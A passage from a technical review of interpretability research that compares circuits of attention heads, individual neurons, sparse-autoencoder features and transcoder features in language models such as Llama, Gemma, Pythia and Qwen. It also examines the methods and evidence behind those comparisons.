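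| Model | Choosing the name | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The differences between the families are large, but the study cannot separate the effect of attention design from the effects of their other differences. Each design is represented by only one family, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts for the fact task differed too, since Pythia was given sentences to complete and Qwen was given questions. A fair test would need pairs of models that differ only in their attention layers.

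The two sets of counts also use different units. In these Qwen models, six or seven query heads share each key–value head, so removing one key–value head disrupts all of them. Venkatesh uses this to explain why the circuits are concentrated, but it also makes them look smaller by definition. If each removal took out a different key–value head, the induction task required disabling 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, more than the 22 and 28 in the two Pythia models. The comparison also reverses on the name task, with six or seven query heads in Qwen and two to five in Pythia. Qwen's circuit is still much smaller only on the fact task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an extreme case, because its configuration lists a single key–value head per layer for all 128 query heads, so removing it would disable the whole layer's attention.

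Qwen's results on facts have another possible explanation. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Almost everything later depends on that layer, so removing the head might damage many unrelated abilities. Venkatesh found that removing random heads from the middle layers did no harm, but did not report the more relevant test of removing the first-layer head during unrelated tasks. Venkatesh also removed heads by setting their values to zero, which can itself cause damage. All six models were weak at the name task, preferring the correct name by only 0.29 to 1.37 logits on average, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small.

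Comparisons within a model family avoid most of these problems, and they show no steady growth in the number of heads a circuit needs as models get larger. From Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, the number of heads needed for induction rose from 22 to 28, while the total number of heads rose from 384 to 1,024. When Venkatesh tested each of three Pythia models on the facts it knew, instead of the facts all three knew, the number of heads needed fell from 135 in the smallest model to 36 in the next and 4 in the largest. The smallest model has only 144 heads, which suggests that the method failed to find a distinct circuit there.

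Of the three claims, only the one about numbers is well supported, and it applies much more to neurons than to heads. There is some evidence that individual units matter less in larger models, but it is unclear whether behaviours occupy a larger share of the model. The claim that neurons become harder to interpret is largely untested. A direct test would take random neurons from models of several sizes, all trained on the same data, and describe and score them with the same tools and texts.

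## Tracing a behaviour through individual neurons

A researcher can start from one behaviour and look for the neurons that affect it, instead of describing every neuron in a model. Arora and colleagues developed a procedure for doing this in Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate how much each neuron affects the behaviour, keep the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit, and check how well the model performs when only those neurons work normally.

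### Measuring how good a circuit is

The procedure needs a single number for the behaviour. For subject–verb agreement, this is the difference between two logits. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example,

m = logit("does") − logit("do")

The measure shows whether the model prefers the right form of the verb, but not how strongly it expects a verb at all.

To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside it to its average value over the dataset. They compare the resulting m with its value in the untouched model, M, and in a model where all the neurons have their average values, written ∅:

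faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

They also run the reverse test, in which the circuit's own neurons take their average values and all the others, C̄, work normally:

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Each m is an average over the test sentences. Suppose m is 4 in the untouched model and 1 with all neurons set to their averages. If the circuit alone gives 3.7, its faithfulness is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.3, completeness is 0.3/3 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name.

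A circuit can pass the first test but fail the second if other neurons or attention heads take over when it is removed, as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small.

Even a perfect score covers only part of the computation. When the circuit consists of neurons, the attention heads keep working normally, so it does not explain how information about "athlete" reaches the last token. The average values also preserve whatever all the dataset's sentences have in common.

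### From integrated gradients to RelP

Activation patching would give each neuron's effect exactly, but it needs a separate run for every neuron at every token. Estimating the effects with gradients takes much less computation. Let Δv be the difference between a neuron's activation on the original sentence and on a contrasting one, such as "The athletes that the managers like". The neuron's estimated effect is Δv times the gradient of m with respect to its activation, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons.

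The estimate can be badly wrong when the effect is not linear. Suppose m rises by 1 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat above that. If the activation is 0 on the contrasting sentence and 4 on the original, the neuron's true effect is 1. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at n points between the two activations:

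IG(v) = Δv · (1/n) Σ_i ∂m/∂v at v_i

Arora and colleagues average the gradient over ten points. In the example these are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is much closer to 1, but computing it takes ten backward passes.

Their preferred method, RelP (relevance patching), needs only one. They developed it at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *RelP*. The model runs forward as usual, but the backward pass treats certain factors as constants, fixed at the values they had on that sentence:

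- In RMSNorm, the constant is the number that divides the vector.
- In the gate function SiLU(g) = g·s, where s is the sigmoid of g, the constant is s.
- In attention, the constants are the attention weights.

What remains is linear except for the product inside a gated neuron, a = s·g·u. Suppose s = 0.88, g = 2 and u = 3, so a = 5.28. The gradient with respect to g is s·u = 2.64, and multiplying it by g gives 5.28. The gradient with respect to u is s·g = 1.76, and multiplying it by u also gives 5.28. Together the two inputs would get credit for 10.56, twice the neuron's activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever it passes through such a product. A neuron's score is

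RelP(v) = Δv · ∂m/∂v, with the gradient from the modified backward pass

Arora and colleagues prove that, with the halving, the credit passed back through each layer adds up to the right total. Their proof covers the version that compares each activation with zero rather than with its value on a contrasting sentence. Individual neurons can still get the wrong share of the total, so researchers have to check the estimates against real interventions.

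Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this for whole layers, using 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of activation patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. But on a benchmark of circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and the best method based on ordinary gradients.

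RelP also misses any effect a neuron has on where a head attends, because it treats attention weights as constants. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly through this kind of effect, by changing the name movers' queries. A neuron with a similar role could be essential and still score near zero.

### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

The agreement benchmark has four types of sentence, in which the verb follows the subject directly or after a phrase such as "near the cars". For each type, Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

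With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations (neurons) were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs, which lack a privileged basis. Circuits made of SAE features were somewhat smaller still. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on par with SAE features. This figure counts a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

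The neurons in one circuit suggest how the model carries out the task. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the circuit's neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers. One of them responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model has to produce the verb, most of the neurons are in the last few layers, and one of these is active before forms of "be".

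Contrasting sentences are easy to write for grammar, but many other behaviours have no obvious contrasting sentence. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without such pairs, using zero as the comparison value. Circuits made of neurons were still much smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The main results also held for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so they are less likely to depend on something peculiar to Llama.

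### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement requires little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions that need two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could answer "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had already used learned features to find signs of these two steps in one of Anthropic's Claude models.

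For this question, the procedure found 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers read the automated descriptions that Choi and colleagues had published for them and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful ones. They sorted these into six groups, which matched the categories from the Claude study:

| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
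| State | 6 | "state" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts that mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations of each group's neurons by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. The "state" neurons may have no effect because the model can infer from "capital" and "Dallas" that the question is about a state, but this is a guess.

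Multiplying a neuron's activation by a negative number reverses its sign and can give it a value it would never normally have. The most convincing result came from a milder intervention on a single neuron. L23/N8079 (neuron 8079 in layer 23) had the highest score in the "say a capital" group and is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

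This is evidence that the model identifies the state before it recalls the capital. Huang and colleagues did not find this kind of single-neuron effect in GPT-2 XL, where they chose neurons by their descriptions alone. Here the researchers first found neurons that affected the answer and then looked for meaningful descriptions among them, so the result doesn't show that one could find such a neuron by searching the descriptions.

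The dataset also contains only one kind of question. If L23/N8079 is specific to capitals, changing it should have little effect on the model's answer to a question about the largest city in Texas. If it helps the model recall facts about places more generally, changing it should alter that answer too.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) chose neurons differently and found an even smaller set in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied additions such as "6+8=" and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" To find where the model combines the two inputs, they first trained a method to find a few directions in the residual stream that, when copied from one prompt to another, change the answer predictably. At the last token, they could change the two inputs separately just before the MLP in layer 18. After it, they could change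 the result instead.

They then looked for neurons in that layer that write mostly in the directions that hold the result. If d is a neuron's output vector and R projects onto those directions, the share is

ω = |R d| / |d|

For addition there were 16 such directions in a space of 4,096, so a random vector would have an ω of about √(16/4,096) ≈ 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons had an ω above 0.4. Setting those 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. Together, the two results show that these 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition, and that the larger drop is not a general effect of zeroing neurons.

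The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds in the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24. Each cluster represents the sum n as an angle of 360° × n/T on its own circle, where T is the cluster's period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angle is 72° for period 10 and 144° for period 5. Each neuron adds its output vector, scaled by its activation, and only the cluster's total points in roughly the right direction.

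The short periods make the result more precise. On the circle with period 100, 22 and 23 are only 3.6° apart, but on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or the reverse.

The same neurons work on months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". They also copied results from month questions into addition prompts. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but for questions like this, the copied result produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then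 failed to convert the sum into a month.

At the last token, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle like those for weekdays and months until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. This weakens the suggestion, drawn from those circles, that the model might add by rotation.

The 28 neurons are only part of the circuit. Feucht and colleagues did not study questions that count backwards, or how later layers convert 14 into February. The drop from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff of 0.4 probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

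### Automating the manual steps

Arora and colleagues' method still required a lot of human judgement. They chose 23 of the 257 neurons for the Texas circuit, and removed 12 neurons by hand from all the circuits they traced this way. Those 12 were always active and appeared in every dataset, so they didn't seem specific to the task, but the answer may still depend on them. The researchers also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections than neurons, and in the agreement task it took about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

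In *ADAG*, the same four researchers automated most of this work. For each neuron in a circuit, the system calculates how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each of the most likely next tokens. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. The similarity of two neurons is the harmonic mean of their input similarity p and output similarity q, with negative values set to zero:

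similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

If two neurons respond to the same tokens (p = 0.9) but have almost unrelated effects (q = 0.1), their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects are opposite, their similarity is zero. This keeps neurons with opposite effects from being grouped together, since those effects would partly cancel out when a researcher changes the whole group. On the state-capital questions, simpler grouping methods put such opposites together in 10% to 23% of pairs, compared with 0.1% or less for *ADAG*.

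Language models then describe each group's inputs and effects. On the hand-made groups from the Texas circuit, the automated descriptions of inputs scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 and 0.78), and the automated descriptions of effects scored higher (0.81 against 0.65). The system had an advantage because it used the same score to choose the best of 20 attempts.

The researchers reran the state-capital task without choosing neurons by hand and divided the circuit into 64 groups. Before any changes, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Setting another group, labelled "Dallas Texas", to zero reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The system had therefore recovered both steps of the task. But most groups had little effect on their own, and a person still had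 to choose the number of groups.

*ADAG* also works on less artificial text. The researchers applied it to more than 150 versions of a prompt that sometimes led the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once, and divided the neurons into 20 groups. They then changed one group at a time and had another model judge 50 answers. With no group changed, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| Group's label | Harmful answers with the group at zero | With the group doubled |
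|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first result fits its label, because removing neurons that redirect the model towards safety should make harmful answers more common. Incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%. The last two results do not fit their labels, since removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The system can therefore find groups of neurons that strongly affect the answer but give them labels that imply the wrong effect. It greatly reduces the work of reading a circuit, but someone still has to test the labels by intervening on the neurons.

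### Why a small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons

The tests of these small circuits use only the task's own inputs, so they can't show that the neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text would get the same score as one that responds only to plural subjects, because the agreement sentences contain no Korean. The circuit would be just as small and faithful.

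In one of the Pythia models, three neurons together detect the phrase "social security". A circuit for that phrase could be tiny and consist entirely of polysemantic neurons.

There are also too few neurons for every behaviour to have its own. If each behaviour needed 200 neurons that did nothing else, Llama 3.1 8B would run out after about 2,300 behaviours. Many neurons must therefore take part in several behaviours, but this doesn't make them polysemantic either. The addition neurons respond to "August", "18:00" and "6", which look unrelated by topic, but the neurons do the same arithmetic in each case.

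The published descriptions of the circuits' neurons don't establish whether each neuron has one function or several. Arora and colleagues found a neuron, L21/N10677, whose negative activations contribute to the answer almost only when a sum ends in 1. Its description is about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron contributes when the sum ends in 7, and its description mentions years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents. The second neuron may respond to any number ending in 7, in which case its description is too narrow. The first could have two unrelated functions, or its description could be wrong. Finding out would require measuring what else activates these neurons in ordinary text, which tracing a circuit does not do.

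## Choosing between neurons and learned features

The neurons in a small circuit may also respond to unrelated things, so researchers who want units with clearer meanings usually train an SAE or a transcoder and study its features instead. But these features belong to a second model, and the original model may not use all of them.

### The case for learned features

The main argument for learned features comes from superposition. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda wrote in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that interpretable features are typically combinations of "extremely many neurons". A circuit made of neurons would then be either enormous or unable to separate one behaviour from another. A transcoder is large enough to give each feature its own entry. Each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and the public collection Gemma Scope includes transcoders with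 262,144 features for each layer.

Learned features also do better in automated tests. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used two tests from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In both, a language model reads a description of a feature and judges 100 short excerpts, half of which activate the feature. In the detection test, it decides whether each excerpt activates the feature. In the fuzzing test, it decides whether the tokens highlighted in each excerpt are the active ones. Guessing would score 50% in either test.

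Paulo and colleagues cite earlier results in which SAE features scored much higher than neurons, even when the comparison used only the most active neurons in a layer. Their own experiments compared SAEs with transcoders. In Pythia-160M, SAE features scored 70.2% on detection and transcoder features 78.7%. A variant called the skip transcoder reached 80.9%. It adds a linear term to the usual transcoder:

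ŷ = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

The term W_skip x can reproduce the linear part of what the MLP does, which may leave the features free to represent the rest.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE on a model whose MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The transcoder recovered these vectors better than the SAE, with an average cosine similarity about 53% higher. This makes sense because the transcoder learns from both the MLP's input and its output, while an SAE learns only from the output.

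*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learned features could replace all of a model's MLP layers. The replacement was a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. For an 18-layer model, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

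Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with neurons by setting every neuron activation below a threshold to zero. Stronger activations were easier to interpret, so a higher threshold left clearer activations but also removed more of the computation. They report that the neurons did worse than transcoders both at reproducing the MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison chose neurons only by the size of their activations, rather than using gradients to trace their effects. The gradient approach later produced small neuron circuits.

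### What can go wrong with learned features

Learned features leave out part of the computation, and their errors can build up when the features replace many layers at once. An accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that a transcoder has found the model's own units, because very different units can produce much the same output. Shabalin and Piotrowski demonstrated this by training new MLPs to copy the outputs of one MLP in Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same number of neurons explained 97.7% of the output's variance, but only 73% of the original neurons had a close match in it. A copy with one eighth as many neurons still explained 85% of the variance, although fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a match.

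Dictionary size also affects which features a researcher finds. A larger SAE often splits one feature into several, as with the base64 features in Bricken and colleagues' study. In a related fault called absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases from a general one. In Paulo and colleagues' example, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a feature for that token already covers it. Someone who tested the general feature would find unexplained gaps in its recall. Transcoders had about as much absorption as SAEs, though the measurements were noisy.

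The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features had only 30% of them in common. TopK SAEs were less consistent across seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

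A feature that fails to recur across SAEs may still reflect something real. Suppose a model uses a two-dimensional plane, and one SAE represents it with directions at 0 and 90 degrees while another uses 45 and 135 degrees. No feature in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the other, but both have found the same plane. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered the same subspace in artificial data but divided it differently. In language models, the features that recurred accounted for most of the reconstruction and predictive performance. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

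### Neurons on benchmarks designed for SAEs

People usually accept these faults because they think neurons are much harder to interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by treating neurons as SAE features. They ran SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, on five language models, first with all the neurons in a layer and then with only the ten most active at each token. The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

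| Units | Description score | Absorption (lower is better) | Probe accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.087 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.025 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.000 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.000 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.007 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The description score measures how well a language model can use a unit's description to predict when the unit is active. The ten most active neurons scored nearly as well as the SAE features, and did so again in Llama 3.1 8B. But they explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, and their probe accuracy was lower than that of neurons with random weights. Thresholding makes neurons easier to describe but discards much of their contribution to the layer's output.

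The random weights also cast doubt on some of the scores. Their description score was only about 0.1 below the SAE's, and they had almost no absorption. An absorption score near zero therefore doesn't show that trained neurons represent a concept cleanly, because the layer may have no general feature for a more specific one to take over from.

One of the researchers also looked at 50 random units of each kind, without knowing which method they came from, and saw no clear pattern in the top texts for 36 of the neurons, 32 of the thresholded neurons, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. With samples this small, the difference between SAE features and neurons is not meaningful. Transcoders did better, mainly because more of their features responded to simple patterns such as a particular word.

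Ye and colleagues then compared the output directions of transcoder features with those of neurons. Only 3% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, while 66% did not exceed 0.3 with any neuron. They could not tell whether the unmatched features separated the meanings of polysemantic neurons or were artifacts of the transcoder.

### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

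Shabalin and Piotrowski studied this question in 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 (0.6 in some analyses) with those of the same half-neuron.

On average, neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features, so they make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary. The comparison by Ye and colleagues counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active, so it understated the overlap in actual use.

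The paper's summary says that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers. Averaged over the second half of each model, the share exceeded 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders and ranged from 14% to 59%. In the first half, it ranged from 10% to 46%. The share usually rose with depth, but it fell in the transcoders for Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

#### Why the share rises with model size

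In the Gemma 3 family, neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger models. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have clearer neurons, because the number of neurons increases with model size while every transcoder has 262,144 features per layer. The table compares the share of neuron features in the second half of each model with the share expected if every half-neuron had exactly one feature.

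| Model | Half-neurons per layer | Share with one feature each | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13,824 | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20,480 | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30,720 | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43,008 | 16.4% | 17.7% |

The close match supports Shabalin and Piotrowski's explanation that the fixed transcoder width causes the rise. It is not evidence that larger models are easier to interpret.

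#### Do the other features match the MLP's computation?

To compare how the transcoder and the MLP work, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum, over the features active at that token, of the outer product d eᵀ, where d is a feature's decoder direction and e its encoder direction. They measured how closely it matched the MLP's Jacobian J with a cosine similarity over all the matrix entries:

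alignment = Σ_ij J_ij T_ij / (|J| |T|)

where T is the transcoder's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 with all features included. Neuron features alone gave about the same value, but the other features alone gave only about 0.05. Almost all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP therefore came from features that copied neurons. Even the complete transcoder was a poor match for how the MLP responds to small changes.

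The test is biased towards neuron features because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. A feature that combines two neurons also links the input of each to the output of the other, and the MLP has no such links. If the neurons' directions are perpendicular and equally weighted, the combined feature's alignment with the two neurons' terms can't exceed 0.71. For a hundred neurons, the limit is 0.1. Low alignment is therefore weaker evidence against features spread over many neurons. The test also covers only small changes, not the larger interventions that researchers use to check a circuit.

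#### Seeds and starting weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. With TopK and about 256,000 features, 89% of neuron features were stable, compared with roughly 3% of the others. Widening the dictionary to a million features raised the number of stable features only from 20,400 to 22,000. The layer has 20,480 half-neurons.

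The result depended on the training method. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders with JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Of 262,144 features, about 67,000 were stable, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so most stable features did not copy neurons. This contradicts the paper's broader claim that only neuron features recur reliably, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave the other stable features for future work. The JumpReLU result also agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that TopK is especially sensitive to the seed.

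One reason for this sensitivity is that many TopK features keep much of their random starting direction through training, so another seed gives different features. The median cosine similarity between a non-neuron feature's final encoder and its starting direction was 0.48. For neuron features it was close to zero, so training had turned them away from their starting directions. Most active features in the JumpReLU transcoder moved considerably, including those that didn't match neurons.

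Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized the encoders near neuron directions instead of at random. The share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. So two dictionaries can reconstruct the layer about equally well with very different features. Neuron features in ordinary transcoders are better evidence about the model than those in neuron-initialized ones, because they started in random directions and came to match neurons during training.

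### Neurons and transcoder features on the same tasks

Neurons can replace the full MLP better than earlier comparisons suggested. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the most active half-neurons at each token, set the others to zero and applied a learned linear correction to the result y:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

They measured two kinds of error. The fraction of variance unexplained compares ŷ with the true MLP output. KL divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement:

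KL = Σ_t p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)]

where p is the original probability of token t and q the new one. Corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but left more variance unexplained.

The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use every part of the output equally. If the true output is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number, replacing the output with (6, 1) causes a large reconstruction error but leaves the predictions unchanged. Replacing it with (10, 0) causes a much smaller error but could change the predictions.

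The comparison gave neurons one advantage, because their correction was trained to reduce KL divergence directly, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the MLP output with few active features. Giving the transcoders the same correction would be a fairer test. Without any correction, the neurons in Gemma 3 4B did worse on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found.

#### Top examples and the full range

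Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are as easy to interpret as transcoder features only at their strongest activations. In their sorting test, a language model saw ten excerpts for each of two units and decided which unit a new excerpt belonged to.

The matching transcoder features may be clearer partly because they are more selective. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a matching feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, so it can leave out many of the weaker activations that make the neuron hard to describe.

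#### Broad properties and word pairs

On 113 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment, code or toxic text, the best single half-neuron had a higher average AUC than the best single dictionary feature in all nine comparisons. In Gemma 3 4B, the averages were 0.88 for half-neurons and 0.85 for dictionary features. The advantage shrank but remained when the classifiers could use 16 units.

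As with other probing results, this doesn't show that the selected neuron represents the property. Shabalin and Piotrowski demonstrated the problem with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers based on neurons very accurately distinguished texts containing a pair from texts containing only one of its words. But in a large text sample, none of the selected neurons activated most strongly on the right pair, while 75.6% of the selected transcoder features did.

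This is the clearest advantage for transcoders, but it too depends on how researchers train them. In Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 0.6% for neurons, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, and 21.7% for a transcoder whose training also required smaller parts of the dictionary to work alone. Gurnee and colleagues' results also suggest that several neurons can detect a word pair together even when none detects it alone.

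Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, did better than the dense models. Neurons in its routed experts matched the right pair in 20.1% of cases. Each layer has 90,112 of these neurons, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B, so there is more room for specialised ones. The result comes from only one mixture-of-experts model.

#### Finding the colour red and adding numbers

Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responded to both "red" and "transparent", another to various colour words, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features whose top examples showed responses only to "red". Combining four neurons gave a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to that of one of these features. A Gemma Scope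 transcoder for the same layer still mixed "red" and "transparent", so transcoders don't always give a clearer result.

For the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, learned features mostly reproduced what researchers had already found with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream as the 28 addition neurons. Removing all 87 features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing the neurons cut it to 23.6%. Sixty-three of the features had output directions close to a neuron's, but removing only those left accuracy at 75.2%. The other 24 had no noticeable effect by themselves, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call them training artifacts. However, accuracy fell much further when all 87 were removed than when only the 63 were, which suggests that the 24 matter in combination with the rest.

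Neurons can also be enough to change a complex behaviour. The chat version of Gemma 3 27B gives increasingly frustrated replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced neurons connected with this behaviour and used Claude to select 41 of them based on each neuron's top examples and output tokens. Multiplying these neurons' output weights by −4 reduced the share of conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 for frustration from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. They present this as a proof of concept, and the result does not show whether transcoder features would have worked as well.

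### Which unit to use

The choice depends on what the researcher needs to know and which part of the model they are studying. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using a transcoder unless it has at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons. In practice, this rules out transcoders for many mixture-of-experts models. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so its transcoder would need over 526,000 features.

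| Purpose | Better unit | Reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find what affects one behaviour in the later layers | Neurons, chosen by their effects | Small circuits are possible without training a second model | The behaviour survives when the circuit is removed |
| Change a behaviour | Neurons first | They are part of the model, so their weights can be edited directly | Unrelated abilities also change |
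| Recognise a broad property of text | Neurons | They matched or beat learned features on standard tasks | The neuron's top examples do not have the property |
| Find a rare phrase or a specific concept | Transcoder features | Single neurons in dense models almost never match word pairs | The feature disappears with a different seed |
| Describe everything a unit responds to | Transcoder features | They stay clearer at weaker activations | The description fits only the top examples |
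| Study the residual stream | SAE features | The stream has no neurons | Features split or change with the SAE's size |
| Study an MLP in a mixture-of-experts model | Neurons | A transcoder may have too few features for the number of neurons | The text sample activates the relevant expert too rarely |
| Show that the model uses a particular feature | Either, with an intervention | Good descriptions and accurate reconstruction are not enough | Changing the unit has no more effect than changing a random one |

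## Training models whose neurons can be interpreted

Researchers can study a finished model through its neurons or through learned features. Someone who controls the training can also design the model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. This is hard to do without losing much performance, which matters because few companies would pay to train a noticeably worse model.

### Making neurons compete

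Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU:

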